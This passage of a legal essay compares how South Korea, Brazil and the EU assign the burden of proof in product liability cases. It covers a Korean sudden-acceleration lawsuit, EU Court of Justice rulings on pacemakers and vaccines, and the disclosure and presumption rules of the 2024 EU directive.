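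On 13 May 2025 the Gangneung branch of the Chuncheon District Court rejected the family's claim, which had grown to 920 million won. The Asia Business Daily's *First On-Site Driving Reenactment and Testimony from ECU Expert in Korea* reports that the judges considered an expert assessment of the recorder's reliability, an analysis of the dashcam's video and sound, and the first court testimony in South Korea by an expert on engine-control software. They concluded that the driver had apparently mistaken the accelerator for the brake and also rejected the claim about the emergency brake.

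Do-hyun's father announced at once that he would appeal, arguing that nobody could confuse the two pedals for about 30 seconds. But a driver who thinks she is already braking may push harder when the car does not slow down, instead of moving her foot. The length of the episode is still some evidence against pedal confusion, since this driver had more time to notice a mistake than one who hits a wall after two seconds.

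### Why everything depends on normal use

Normal use of a car includes pressing the correct pedal. A claimant who must prove normal use therefore has to prove that the driver did not press the accelerator by mistake, which is the main question in the case. The court reaches the presumption only if she proves this, and even then the presumption adds very little, because a car that accelerates while its driver is braking almost certainly has something wrong with it.

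The Supreme Court reasoned this way in 2004, before the statute existed. In a sudden acceleration case, it found that the driver had probably pressed the wrong pedal. The claimant had therefore not shown that the accident happened during normal driving, and the court refused to presume a defect.

*Product Liability and Safety 2025*, a guide by lawyers at the Korean firm Kim & Chang, describes the same pattern under Article 3-2 (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025). It reports that courts have "frequently accepted" manufacturers' arguments that the claimant was not using the product normally, but have rarely accepted their arguments about the other two conditions.

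The same conditions can work well in other cases, such as that of the exploding television. Watching television is obviously normal use, and nobody thought the owner had caused the explosion by operating the set incorrectly. The rule suits accidents in which the user's conduct is easy to establish but the product's inner workings are not, whereas in a sudden acceleration case both are in doubt.

The order of proof also favours the manufacturer. KG Mobility had to prove another cause only after the family had proved its three conditions. Before then, it could use the recorder to dispute that the car had been used normally, which the family had to prove, so the family would have lost even if the judges had been undecided about which pedal the driver pressed.

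### What a recorder can distinguish

An event data recorder is usually part of the airbag controller. It receives the pedal position from the same engine computer that controls the throttle, as in the Toyotas, so it does not directly record what the driver's foot did.

The recording's usefulness depends on where the suspected fault lies. If the pedal signal is correct but the computer opens the throttle anyway, the recorder should show an open throttle and an untouched pedal, which would be excellent evidence for the driver. But if a fault makes the computer register a fully pressed accelerator when nobody is touching it, the computer will open the throttle and pass the same false value to the recorder. The recording will then look just like one from a driver who pressed the wrong pedal.

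The second possibility is the strongest argument against relying on the recorder, because the recorder's reading comes from the system that the claimant says failed. Another is that the manufacturer chose what the device records and often supplies the equipment for reading it. In Gangneung, the recorder also covered only the last five seconds of an episode that lasted about half a minute, so it could not show how the acceleration began.

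There are also good arguments for trusting the recorder. A false pedal signal would have to indicate a firmly pressed accelerator, not some random value. The brake has its own switch, so if the recording also shows no braking, either there was a second fault or the driver was not braking. Investigators can also compare the recording with evidence from outside the car's computers, such as street camera video, which may show whether the brake lights came on. After a car killed nine people near Seoul City Hall in July 2024, forensic scientists matched a mark on the sole of the driver's shoe to the accelerator pedal.

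The recording's value as evidence depends heavily on the recorder's independence, as a rough calculation shows. Assume again that pedal error causes nine of these crashes for every one caused by an electronic fault, and that pedal error almost always produces a recording of a pressed accelerator. If only one electronic fault in a hundred would produce the same recording, such a recording raises the odds of pedal error from 9 to 1 to about 900 to 1. If half of all electronic faults would, it raises them only to 18 to 1.

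The claimant does not win in either case. If she persuades the judge to ignore the recorder completely, the odds are still 9 to 1 against her. Attacking the recorder's reliability can therefore only remove the manufacturer's best evidence, and she still needs her own evidence that the driver was braking. The family in the Gangneung case attempted more with their re-enactment, which they hoped would show that the recorded speeds were inconsistent with a pressed accelerator.

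### How often claimants win

The government's vehicle recall centre received nearly 800 reports of suspected sudden acceleration between 2010 and early 2024 and did not attribute any of them to a defect. One would expect this result whether drivers' mistakes caused all the incidents or a few came from software faults that leave no trace, like those the Toyota claimants alleged.

The best result for a claimant came in a case against BMW. In May 2018 a BMW sedan ran along the hard shoulder of an expressway at more than 200 km/h with its hazard lights flashing, then crashed, killing the driver and her husband. Their children lost at first, but in November 2020 an appeal division of the Seoul Central District Court awarded them 40 million won each. The court inferred from the woman's driving that she had been using the car normally, and it presumed a defect under the older case law. BMW's Korean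 subsidiary appealed to the Supreme Court, which had not ruled by mid-2024.

The hazard lights show that the driver knew something was wrong and was trying to warn other people but, like the skid marks in Bookout's case, they do not show which pedal she was pressing. The speed helps the family more, because a car has to accelerate hard for a long stretch to get from an ordinary motorway speed to 200 km/h, and that is difficult to explain as a momentary slip. Even so, the appeal judges were more willing to find normal use than other Korean courts have been, and a stricter court could easily have reached the opposite result on the same evidence.

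Criminal trials give some idea of how strong the evidence of pedal error can be, because prosecutors must prove the driver's fault to a much higher standard. On 4 December 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a five-year prison sentence for the City Hall driver and found no error in the lower courts' rejection of a sudden acceleration defence (*Supreme Court upholds 5 year prison term in Seoul City Hall Station*, 2025). A court on Jeju Island sentenced a 62-year-old man to four years in prison after his rented van hit pedestrians at a ferry port (임, 2026, *“급발진 아닌 과실”…‘14명 사상’ 우도 돌진사고 60대 렌터카 운전자 금고 4년*).

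Some drivers benefit from the higher standard of proof in criminal cases. One court acquitted a driver after a fatal accident because the car might have accelerated by itself, but appeal judges in Daejeon reversed the acquittal in October 2024 and found the driver at fault, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Sudden Acceleration Fatal Accident" First Trial Acquittal Overturned*. The police in Gangneung decided in 2023 not to refer Do-hyun's grandmother for prosecution. That decision is consistent with the later civil judgment, because evidence too weak for a criminal conviction can still show that a driver more likely than not pressed the wrong pedal.

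The most convincing evidence of which pedal a driver pressed comes from cameras pointed at the driver's feet. In November 2023 a taxi hit a wall in Seoul, and the driver insisted that the brakes had failed. Video from a camera in the footwell showed the driver pressing the accelerator repeatedly and never touching the brake. This is only one case, but it shows that an honest driver can be completely wrong about what happened. Footwell cameras may also be a cheap solution to the problem of proof, since they do not depend on the engine computer and drivers can install them without the manufacturer's help.

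A claimant can also accept that the driver made a pedal error and argue that the car should have been designed to limit the harm. In the 2004 case the Supreme Court accepted that a design may be defective if a reasonable alternative would have prevented or reduced the harm from such an error, but it rejected that particular claim. The argument becomes stronger as the technology spreads. In June 2026 Hyundai was extending a system that detects pedal errors and stops the car from lunging to more of its mass-market combustion models, according to 이데일리's *'급발진 논란' 이제 그만…현대차 '페달 오조작 방지' 본격 확대* (2026). The claimant would have to prove the design defect directly, without Article 3-2, and show that such a system was feasible when the manufacturer sold the car, which is harder for a 2018 model than for a new one.

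### The bill named after Do-hyun

Do-hyun's family petitioned the National Assembly to change the law and collected 50,000 signatures, but the first bills lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *Need to Amend the Law So That Manufacturers Determine the Cause* describes new calls for legislation after the Gangneung judgment. On 1 December 2026, a subcommittee approved an amendment known as the Do-hyun Act. The full committee planned to vote on 3 December, and supporters expected the bill to pass by the end of the year after review by the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, according to *급발진 입증 부담 낮춘 '도현이법', 정무위 소위 통과...車·가전 등 모든 제조물 적용* (정, 2026).

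The amendment would no longer require claimants to prove that the cause of the harm lay within the manufacturer's effective control. 정 explains that consumers could prove this only by taking the car apart or analysing design and production documents. Claimants would still have to prove that the product was used normally and that such harm does not ordinarily occur without a defect. A committee official described the change as a slight relaxation, not the strong reversal some consumers had wanted. The amendment would apply to all products, including household appliances.

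If Kim and colleagues are right about which condition courts rely on, the deletion will do little for families like Do-hyun's. Courts seldom reject claims on the ground that the cause lay outside the manufacturer's control, and the family lost because of the pedals. But reported cases do not include people who never sued because they could not afford an engineer. Those people may benefit, particularly if their product is a heater or battery that they were obviously using normally.

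A full reversal might not have helped the family either. The Gangneung judges thought pedal error was the more likely explanation, so KG Mobility would probably have won even if it had carried the burden of proof from the start. A reversal would have changed the result only if the judges had distrusted the recorder enough to be undecided, or had thought a defect more likely but not quite proved.

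The bill's disclosure rules may be more important. A court could order a manufacturer to hand over material needed to prove the defect or the harm, or to calculate damages. If the manufacturer refused without a good reason, the court could accept the claimant's version of the facts as true. Judges could also issue confidentiality orders to protect trade secrets. Under these rules, a claimant could ask how the pedal signal reaches the recorder and whether engineers have ever seen a false reading. The recorder's value as evidence depends on the answers. The new rules would cover only lawsuits filed after the law takes effect, so Do-hyun's family could not use them in the case that led to the bill.

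### Brazil leaves the decision to the judge

By contrast, Article 6(VIII) of Brazil's Consumer Defence Code of 1990 gives consumers a right to have their claims made easier to pursue. This includes reversing the burden of proof when the judge finds, under "ordinary rules of experience", either that the claim is plausible or that the consumer is at a disadvantage. Brazilian courts count a lack of technical knowledge as a disadvantage, so almost anybody who sues a carmaker over its software could qualify.

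The judge does not have to order a reversal, and consumers still need some evidence that the events they describe took place. If the judge does order one, the company has to disprove the disputed point from the start. A company that learns of this burden only from the final judgment has lost its chance to call an expert or preserve a part. In 2011 the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for such disputes, held that judges should preferably decide on the reversal while preparing the case for trial, or else give the company a new opportunity to produce evidence.

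The same ruling distinguished this power from reversals that the Code imposes without a judge's order. Under Article 12, a manufacturer sued over an accident escapes liability if it proves that the product had no defect, or that the consumer or somebody else was solely to blame. Article 6(VIII) therefore matters more for what Article 12 leaves the consumer to prove, such as the causal link between the product and the harm, and for disputes about products that simply do not work properly.

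If the Gangneung crash had happened in Brazil, the manufacturer would still win if the judge trusted the recorder, because the recording would prove that the driver was to blame. But if the judge thought the recorder might be repeating the engine computer's own mistake and found no other useful evidence, the manufacturer would lose because it had not proved that the driver was at fault or that the car was sound. On the same evidence in South Korea, the family would lose because they had not proved normal use.

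### Fixed conditions and discretion

With fixed conditions, both sides know before a lawsuit what they will have to prove. A Korean manufacturer can decide which records to keep, a claimant's lawyer can estimate whether a case is worth bringing, and an appeal court can check whether the trial judge applied the conditions correctly. But the legislature has to guess in advance which facts a claimant will be able to prove. Article 3-2 takes its conditions from cases about products such as televisions, where normal use was easy to show. Those conditions work poorly when the main dispute is about what the user did.

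In a sudden acceleration case, a judge with discretion over the burden of proof could leave the claimant to prove the car's speed and path but require the manufacturer to prove that the recorder's pedal reading was independent of the suspected fault, because the manufacturer is much better placed to investigate that point. Korean judges cannot do this under Article 3-2, and the pending bill would not change that.

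But two judges may treat the same crash differently, and a manufacturer cannot easily predict which judge it will get. Plausibility is also an awkward test for rare failures, because a judge who believes drivers cause nearly all of these crashes may consider every claim of sudden acceleration implausible, including the few that are true. The alternative test of disadvantage avoids this problem, but consumers can meet it so easily that it hardly helps a judge tell strong claims from weak ones.

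Under Article 373 of Brazil's 2015 Code of Civil Procedure, a judge may not shift the burden of proof to a party that would find it impossible or excessively difficult to discharge. A carmaker that understands its software but keeps the details secret cannot rely on this limit, but a company whose own engineers don't understand its machine has a much better argument against having to prove what went wrong.

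## Pacemakers and vaccines: limits set by the EU Court of Justice

The EU's 1985 product liability directive has left member states much less freedom than South Korea and Brazil had to decide who has to prove what. Article 4 makes the injured person prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Article 7 lists the manufacturer's defences, which the manufacturer has to prove. On the points it covers, the directive sets one rule for the whole EU, so a national law may not be more generous to either side.

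The directive does not explain how a claimant may prove these things. It leaves each country to set its own rules on disclosure and on what kinds of evidence a court may accept, provided that those rules do not undermine the directive. A country could therefore make a fact easier to prove, but could not change who had to prove it. Judges who were unsure whether a national rule went too far could ask the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. Between 2014 and 2017 the Court answered such questions about a drug, two heart implants and a vaccine.

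### A right to question the drug maker

Ms S., a German woman with diabetes, took Levemir, a drug made by Novo Nordisk, from 2004 to June 2006. She developed lipoatrophy, a loss of fatty tissue under the skin, at the injection sites. She sued the company under section 84a of the German Medicines Act for information about this side effect.

Section 84a, in force since August 2002, gives this right to anyone with facts that justify assuming a medicine harmed them. The company must disclose the side effects, interactions and suspected cases it knows about, and anything else that bears on whether the harm is acceptable. It can refuse if the claimant does not need the information to find out whether they have a claim, or if a law or an overriding interest requires secrecy.

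Novo Nordisk lost in two Berlin courts and argued its case before the Bundesgerichtshof, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the directive allowed the German rule. The Court held in *Novo Nordisk Pharma GmbH gegen S* (2014) that it did. It reasoned that the information might help Ms S. collect evidence, but she would still have to prove her case, and the company would keep all its defences. The rule merely corrected a considerable imbalance in access to information about the product.

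This reasoning is sound, since a company that hands over its files still wins if the files prove nothing. But a company can disclose only what it knows, so Ms S. might have received very little if Novo Nordisk had never studied lipoatrophy. The 2002 reform also introduced a presumption that a medicine caused the harm if it was capable of doing so in the circumstances, judged by factors such as the dose, the timing and the patient's health. This presumption is much closer to a reversal of the burden of proof than a right to information is, and the Court of Justice did not rule on it.

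### Pacemakers that nobody examined

In July 2005 doctors received an urgent letter about two models of Guidant pacemaker. A part that sealed the device could gradually decay. This might drain the battery early and stop the pacemaker from stimulating the heart without warning. Doctors could sometimes detect a device that was already failing, but Guidant had found no test to predict which devices would fail later. It advised doctors to consider replacing the pacemakers of patients who depended on them, and offered free replacements.

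The Bundesgerichtshof's *Produkthaftung im Bereich der Medizintechnik* (2015) reports that Guidant had sold 78,000 of the pacemakers, and that about 28,000 were still in patients' bodies. The company predicted that between 0.17 and 0.51 per cent of these would fail during their remaining life, and in January 2006 it raised the estimate to between 0.31 and 0.88 per cent, or about 87 to 246 devices. An expert put the probability of failure at 17 to 20 times the usual rate.

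Surgeons replaced two patients' pacemakers later in 2005, and the old devices were destroyed before anybody tested them. The patients' health insurer, AOK, claimed €2,655 for one and €5,914 for the other, based on the cost of the original implants. Boston Scientific, which had absorbed the importer, replied that nobody had shown either device to be faulty.

If AOK had needed to prove that these two devices were going to fail, it would have lost. Even on Guidant's highest estimate, each had less than a 1 per cent chance of failing, far below the ordinary standard of proof.

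In *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH gegen AOK Sachsen-Anhalt* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union avoided this problem by relying on the definition of a defect in Article 6 of the directive. It held that the devices lacked the expected safety because of their "abnormal potential for damage", in the English text quoted by the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Every pacemaker in the group carried this risk, including those that would have worked perfectly for years. A court could therefore treat all of them as defective without finding a fault in the patient's own device.

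AOK still bore the burden of proof, but meeting it was now much easier because AOK had to show only that the group of devices had an abnormal risk and that the patients' devices belonged to that group. Guidant's letter supplied most of that evidence.

The danger to life determined how much safety patients could expect. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH*, the manufacturers wanted the court to apply the expectations of medical specialists, who know that no implant is completely safe. The Bundesgerichtshof preferred the patient's point of view, because the patient relies on the pacemaker, and thought that a patient could expect almost no margin of error. A failure rate of half a per cent might be tolerable in a kettle, which the owner can replace when it stops working, but a patient who depends on a pacemaker cannot safely wait to see whether it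 fails.

### How abnormal the risk must be

The Court of Justice limited its answer to products "such as" pacemakers and implantable defibrillators, and did not say how high the risk had to be. This is a problem in cases like the defibrillator one, where Guidant had confirmed only four faults among 46,000 devices (about one in 11,500). A magnetic switch could stick, which might prevent the device from detecting a deadly heart rhythm and delivering a life-saving shock.

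In its referral, the Bundesgerichtshof asked about a series in which a "significant number" of devices had malfunctioned. In its final judgment, the court accepted that the defibrillator was defective because the series had a potentially fatal malfunction, and the headnote no longer mentioned a significant number. The expert had compared the pacemakers' failure rate with that of similar devices, but the defibrillator judgment contains no such comparison. *Is There a Defect in the European Court's Defect Test?* (Bergkamp, 2017) discusses what risk is acceptable. Without a baseline, a few failures in a very large series could make every device in it defective, although no manufacturer can reduce the failure rate to zero.

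The claimants still had to show that the replacement operation was necessary. AOK succeeded because Guidant had advised doctors to consider replacing the pacemakers. For the defibrillators, Guidant had recommended only that doctors switch off the magnet function, so the Bundesgerichtshof sent that case back to the lower court to decide whether this would have been enough. Boston Scientific's development risk defence failed in the pacemaker case because the expert thought manufacturers could already have made better seals in 1999.

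Proving a defect in this way also does not prove that the device caused a later injury. Suppose a patient with one of these pacemakers dies, and an examination shows that it had stopped early. If such failures are 20 times as common in this group as usual, about 19 out of 20 result from the group's extra risk, so the defect very probably explains the failure. But if nobody can examine the pacemaker, the family does not know whether it stopped, and the patient may have died of heart disease while it was working normally. If a court applied the ruling to copies of one software model, proof of a defect would likewise not prove that it caused a particular injury, even though all the copies contain the same code.

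### Multiple sclerosis after a vaccination

In the vaccine case, causation itself was in doubt. A Frenchman, Mr W, received three injections against hepatitis B between late 1998 and July 1999. In August 1999 he began to have symptoms that led to a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis in November 2000. He and members of his family sued the manufacturer, Sanofi Pasteur, in 2006, and he died in 2011.

His lawyers relied on the short time between the vaccination and his first symptoms, and on the fact that neither he nor his family had any history of the disease. French law lets judges draw conclusions from circumstantial evidence if it is serious, specific and consistent. *Cour de cassation, 22 mai 2008* (2008), a note by the Paris public hospitals group AP-HP, describes six rulings that the Cour de cassation gave on a single day about this kind of proof in hepatitis B vaccine cases.

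Judges disagreed about whether Mr W's evidence was good enough. Smillie, Eccleston-Turner and Cooper (2017), in *C-621/15*, recount that he won in Nanterre in 2009. The appeal court in Versailles accepted that his evidence could prove causation but not a defect. After the Cour de cassation quashed that decision, an appeal court in Paris found that he had not proved causation. It pointed out that health authorities had rejected any link, that nobody knew what causes multiple sclerosis, and that the disease probably begins months or years before the first symptoms. Between 92 and 95 per cent of patients have no family history of it.

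The Cour de cassation then asked the Court of Justice whether the directive allowed proof of this kind when medical research had not established a link. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-621/15* (2017), a court may rely on serious, specific and consistent evidence, which could include the timing of the illness, the patient's medical and family history, and a significant number of reported cases after vaccination. If courts accepted only conclusive proof from medical research, claimants would find it excessively difficult, or even impossible, to win when research neither confirmed nor ruled out a link.

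The judges required national courts to consider the manufacturer's evidence too, and allowed them to find for the claimant only if a defect appears to be the most plausible explanation for the harm. The judges also barred courts and legislatures from drawing up a list of facts that automatically proves causation.

### Whether the ruling lets weak science through

Smillie and colleagues object that the Court of Justice misdescribed the research when it wrote that science "neither confirms nor rules out" a link. A few studies had suggested a link and some were inconclusive, but the great majority, including some with several thousand participants, had found none. Medical Xpress (2017) also reported that many studies had found no relationship. Smillie and colleagues argue that the judges gave too much weight to individual cases and that the ruling could encourage distrust of vaccines. They cite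 a 2016 survey in which 41 per cent of French respondents disagreed that vaccines are safe, compared with 13 per cent worldwide.

The three kinds of evidence mentioned by the Court of Justice are weak signs that a vaccine caused a disease. Suppose a million adults receive a vaccine that has no effect on multiple sclerosis, and 5 in every 100,000 adults develop their first symptoms each year. About 50 of the vaccinated people will fall ill within a year of their last injection, about four of them in the first month. At least 46 of the 50 will have no family history of the disease. If their doctors report these cases, all three kinds of evidence will exist, although the vaccine caused none of the cases.

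The lack of a family history is almost no evidence that the vaccine caused a patient's disease. Even if the vaccine caused some cases and none of those patients had affected relatives, the lack of a family history would raise the odds that the vaccine was the cause by only about 9 per cent, because at least 92 per cent of other patients have no family history either. Finding out whether the vaccine raises the risk requires comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated people, as the large studies did.

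The Court of Justice did not find that the vaccine had harmed Mr W. It allowed French judges to consider circumstantial evidence and told them to consider Sanofi's evidence as well, which would include the studies. Smillie and colleagues therefore overstate the ruling when they write that the court approved compensation for the family. Wnukiewicz-Kozłowska and Drozdowska endorse the ruling in *Causal Effect Relationship in Medical Cases*.

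Another good argument for the ruling is that scientists may not have studied whether a new or rarely used product can cause a particular illness. Timing and medical history may then be the best evidence available, and a rule that demanded research would protect manufacturers who had never commissioned any. This argument does not apply to a vaccine that scientists have studied in thousands of people, so the ruling would have been better if the judges had distinguished between a lack of research and a large body of research that found no link.

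### A harmful vaccine without a proven defect

The French courts did not become much more generous to claimants after the ruling. In October 2017 the Cour de cassation (2017) decided the case of a nurse, Mme X, who had received 13 hepatitis B injections between 1986 and 1993 because she was not producing antibodies. Doctors diagnosed her with multiple sclerosis in 1998. A lower court had awarded her €332,718, and an earlier appeal judgment had settled that the vaccines caused her illness.

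The claimant lost because she had not proved that the vaccines were defective. Her lawyers argued that the evidence of causation should also create a presumption of a defect, which Sanofi would then have to disprove. The Cour de cassation held that Article 4 requires proof of both a defect and causation, though the same evidence may be enough for both if the trial judges find it convincing.

The appeal judges in Paris had not found it convincing. They considered the number of injections a question of how doctors had used the vaccine. The timing was uncertain, because her first symptoms might date from 1992 or 1995. Some experts seriously doubted that the vaccine was safe, but the judges refused to infer a defect from a lack of scientific certainty that it was harmless. They also compared her small risk of multiple sclerosis with her high risk of catching hepatitis B at work, and concluded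 that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks.

This result can be reconciled with the pacemaker ruling, in which AOK won although nobody knew whether the devices had a fault, because a defect depends on the safety people are entitled to expect. A useful vaccine may meet that standard even if it harms a very small number of people. The Court of Justice had dealt only briefly with this point. According to its press release, a judge who finds the vaccine to be the most plausible cause of the disease might conclude that it "therefore" lacks the expected safety. The French judges were right to treat defect and causation as separate questions, although this leaves someone like Mme X without compensation from the manufacturer for an illness that the courts accept its product caused.

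### Where inference becomes reversal

According to the Court of Justice, reasoning from clues does not reverse the burden of proof because the claimant must supply the clues and convince the judge. If the judge remains undecided, the claimant loses, whereas an automatic presumption would let her win.

The judges gave two reasons for banning automatic presumptions. An irrebuttable presumption would make the manufacturer's scientific evidence useless. Even a rebuttable one would force the manufacturer to defend itself before the court had considered whether the claimant's evidence was convincing.

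In practice the line is less clear, partly because of the phrase "most plausible explanation". Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a vaccine caused a claimant's multiple sclerosis and an 80 per cent chance that something unidentified did. The vaccine is then the most plausible explanation anyone can name, but it is probably not the cause. A judge who compared only the named explanations would in effect require the manufacturer to find the true cause of the disease, which is still unknown. The Court of Justice also required a "sufficiently high degree of probability", so the better reading is that judges must take account of possible unknown causes.

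A national court could also create an automatic presumption without saying so, by accepting the same few facts in every case. The Cour de cassation would find this hard to prevent, because it largely leaves the assessment of evidence to lower courts. French decisions have not followed such a pattern. AP-HP's *Cour de cassation, chambre civile, 25 novembre 2010, n°09-71.013* (2010) describes a medical student who lost although his symptoms had begun two months after his last injection. Mr W had won in Nanterre the year before on similar evidence. Such inconsistency results from leaving judges free to weigh the evidence, and it makes the outcome of a claim hard to predict.

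Under these rulings, an EU country probably could not have adopted South Korea's Article 3-2, because the article's presumption follows automatically from a fixed list of facts. Only the EU legislature could allow such presumptions, by replacing the 1985 directive, as it did in 2024.

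## The EU's 2024 directive: disclosure first, then presumptions

In October 2024 the EU replaced the 1985 directive and introduced automatic presumptions of its own. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a claimant can first ask for the manufacturer's evidence. If the manufacturer withholds it, or the claimant still cannot prove her case with it, the court may have to presume what is missing. The legislators explained their reasons in recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles in the adopted version, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals cannot override them.

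Suppose a manufacturer puts an insulin pump on the market in 2027. One night the pump delivers far too much insulin, and the patient spends a week in hospital. She believes the software miscalculated the dose, while the manufacturer believes she entered the wrong settings.

### Access to the manufacturer's evidence

Article 9 applies only once the patient has sued, and she must present facts and evidence "sufficient to support the plausibility" of her claim. The directive does not define plausibility, but it must be a lower standard than the likelihood that Article 10 sometimes requires later. Otherwise, she would need the company's evidence to get it. Hospital records of a severe overdose and a photograph of normal-looking settings would probably be enough, but a bare assertion that the pump must have failed probably would not.

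The company must then disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, such as the pump's record of doses or complaints about the same model. According to recital 42, it may also have to create documents by compiling or classifying evidence it already has, for instance a list of reported overdoses sorted by software version. The recital's wording does not cover new tests.

Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate. The patient could expect to see the code that calculates doses, but probably not the code that draws the menus. The judge has to consider trade secrets and other confidential information, including that of third parties. If the company must reveal a secret, the judge can protect it during and after the lawsuit. The measures in recital 45 include limiting who may read the documents or attend hearings, and giving people only redacted copies. The judge also has to consider the claimant's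 right to a fair trial, because secrecy measures can hamper her experts, as they did in the Toyota litigation.

A court can order a party to present its evidence in an "easily accessible and easily understandable manner" if the cost and effort are proportionate. This would help a claimant who receives disclosure like the 123,000 pages Tesla produced four days before a hearing in Florida. It also addresses technical illiteracy, one of the obstacles Burrell described, although a company can't explain evidence it doesn't understand itself.

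The patient must also disclose the pump, her phone or her medical history if the manufacturer shows that it needs them for its defence. Article 9 does not cover evidence that only a third party holds, so national law determines whether either side can get it.

### When the company refuses

Article 10(1) leaves the burden of proof on the claimant, as the 1985 directive did. But under Article 10(2), the court must presume that the product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires.

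The claimant does not have to prove bad faith, which the claimants in *Benavides* could not do. A company that held a crash record but carelessly failed to find it would probably face the presumption, even if it searched in good faith. The claimant still needs some reason to think that the record exists. If the company has deleted the record, it can argue that Article 9 does not apply because the record is no longer at its disposal. The claimant would then depend on national rules about destroyed evidence, which the directive does not change.

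Refusing to disclose evidence also leads only to a presumption of defect, which is sometimes the wrong penalty. Suppose both sides accept that the pump was defective but disagree about whether the overdose caused the patient's later heart trouble. If the company withholds its clinical data, the court will presume a defect that nobody disputes, and the patient will still have to prove causation.

Some companies may choose to lose a case rather than disclose their code, for example when a patient claims €8,000 and the company considers the code worth millions. That patient would have no reason to complain, but the evidence would stay hidden from the next one.

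### Safety rules, missing logs and exploding bottles

The court must also presume a defect if the claimant proves that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule that protects against the kind of damage she suffered. A charger's violation of a fire-safety rule, for example, would not trigger this presumption in a claim about an incorrect dose.

Recital 46 applies this presumption to products that lack the means to log their operation where the law requires it. This resembles the German duty to secure findings, but it fits awkwardly with the article, which covers only rules that protect against the damage. A log helps to explain an overdose afterwards but does not prevent it. A court that follows the recital would have to accept that logs protect people indirectly, perhaps because they help manufacturers find faults before more people get hurt.

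The recital also helps claimants only where some law requires a log. A car like Ida St. John's, whose computer did not record software failures, would trigger the presumption only if a safety rule required it to record them. The computer in Millentine Coates's car could record a crash but did not record hers, so someone in her position would have to argue that a recorder that fails in a crash does not meet the legal requirement.

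The third ground for presuming a defect is an obvious malfunction that causes damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. The legislators' example is a glass bottle that explodes, so Gladys Escola could easily establish a defect under this rule. They considered it unnecessarily burdensome to make claimants prove a defect that nobody could seriously dispute.

Reasonably foreseeable use is a broader condition than the normal use that claimants must prove in South Korea. Under recital 31, it includes some misuse, such as mistakes caused by poor concentration. A driver who presses the wrong pedal may therefore be using the car in a foreseeable way. But a car that speeds up when she presses the accelerator has not malfunctioned, so the judge would still have to decide which pedal she pressed. Similarly, the insulin patient can rely on an obvious malfunction only if she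 shows that her own settings did not cause the overdose.

Recital 34 allows courts to consider a product recall as evidence, but a recall alone is not enough to create a presumption. If recalls automatically counted against manufacturers, manufacturers would have a reason to delay them.

### From the defect to the damage

Under Article 10(3), the court must presume that a defect caused the damage if the defect has been established and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it. Under Recital 47, judges should assess this mainly by looking at similar cases. If the patient proves a dosing fault, dangerously low blood sugar would be a typical result, but her later heart trouble would be harder to bring within the presumption. New products have few similar cases for comparison, so the presumption is hardest to invoke when a product's risks are poorly understood.

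The article does not make clear whether a presumed defect counts as an established one. If it does, a court could presume the defect from a company's refusal to disclose its dose records, and the causal link from the type of injury. This seems the better reading, because a defendant who has failed to rebut the presumption of a defect should not be able to contest the defect again when the court turns to causation. But a court that presumes a defect because evidence is missing may not know what the defect is, which makes it hard to say what damage it would typically cause.

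### When disclosure is not enough

Article 10(4) applies when a claimant has received the company's evidence but still faces excessive difficulties, "in particular due to technical or scientific complexity", in proving a defect or a causal link. If she shows that the defect or the link is likely, the court must presume it. The court can presume both if she meets the conditions for both.

Recital 48 lists factors for judges to consider, including the complexity of the product (such as an innovative medical device), the technology (such as machine learning), the data, and the causal link (such as the link between a medicine or food and a later illness). The claimant has to argue that her difficulties are excessive but does not have to prove it. This is sensible, because she may need an expert who already understands the machine to prove why it is hard to understand.

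Neither the article nor the recital settles whether expense counts as an excessive difficulty. Suppose an engineer could find the fault in the pump's code for €60,000. The evidence can be understood, but nobody would spend that much to recover €8,000. The words "in particular" leave room for difficulties other than complexity, and a court that ignored cost would give the least help to people with modest claims. But if cost alone were enough, courts would find excessive difficulties in almost every small case about software.

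### How likely is "likely"?

Recital 42 leaves the ordinary standard of proof to national law, which differs considerably between countries. German judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true, though not beyond every doubt. Irish judges, like Californian ones, ask only whether it is more probable than not. Courts do not use precise figures, but suppose that the German standard is 90 per cent and the Irish one is anything above 50.

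If "likely" also means above 50 per cent, Article 10(4) helps German claimants a great deal. A patient who persuades the judge that a defect is 70 per cent probable would lose under the ordinary German rule but win under Article 10(4). In Ireland she would win under either rule. The article's two conditions would conflict there, because a claimant who can show that a defect is more probable than not has already proved it, and can hardly claim that proving it is excessively difficult.

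A court could avoid this by reading "likely" as a standard below the national one. Recital 48 gives this reading some support, since the legislators wanted to relieve claimants of "the usual standard of proof". An Irish judge might then accept a probability of 40 per cent. But the manufacturer would have to pay even though its product was probably sound, and "likely" would mean different things in different countries. Such variation is difficult to reconcile with Article 3, which forbids member states to set a different level of protection unless the directive allows it.

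The wording is ambiguous about how high a threshold "likely" sets in Article 10. A manufacturer has a defence under Article 11 if it is "probable" that the defect arose after the sale, so the drafters may have chosen "likely" to indicate a lower threshold. The German wording does not support this argument, because the German government's bill to implement the directive, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), uses *wahrscheinlich* for both. Recital 48 also refers to "a likely cause", which could describe one of several causes that each have a probability below 50 per cent.

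"More probable than not" seems the best reading of "likely" in Article 10(4). It gives the word one meaning throughout the EU and holds claimants and manufacturers to the same threshold, though it leaves Article 10(4) with almost no effect in Ireland. Only the Court of Justice can settle the point, and it will need a suitable case first.

Another problem arises when the claimant relies on the article for both the defect and the causal link. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the pump was defective, and a 60 per cent chance that a defect, if there was one, caused the illness. Both points are likely, but the chance that a defect caused the illness is only 36 per cent. The ordinary rule has the same weakness, though if each point is 90 per cent likely, the combined probability is still 81 per cent. A judge could avoid the problem by asking whether it is likely overall that a defect in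 the pump made the patient ill.

### Does the directive avoid a reversal?

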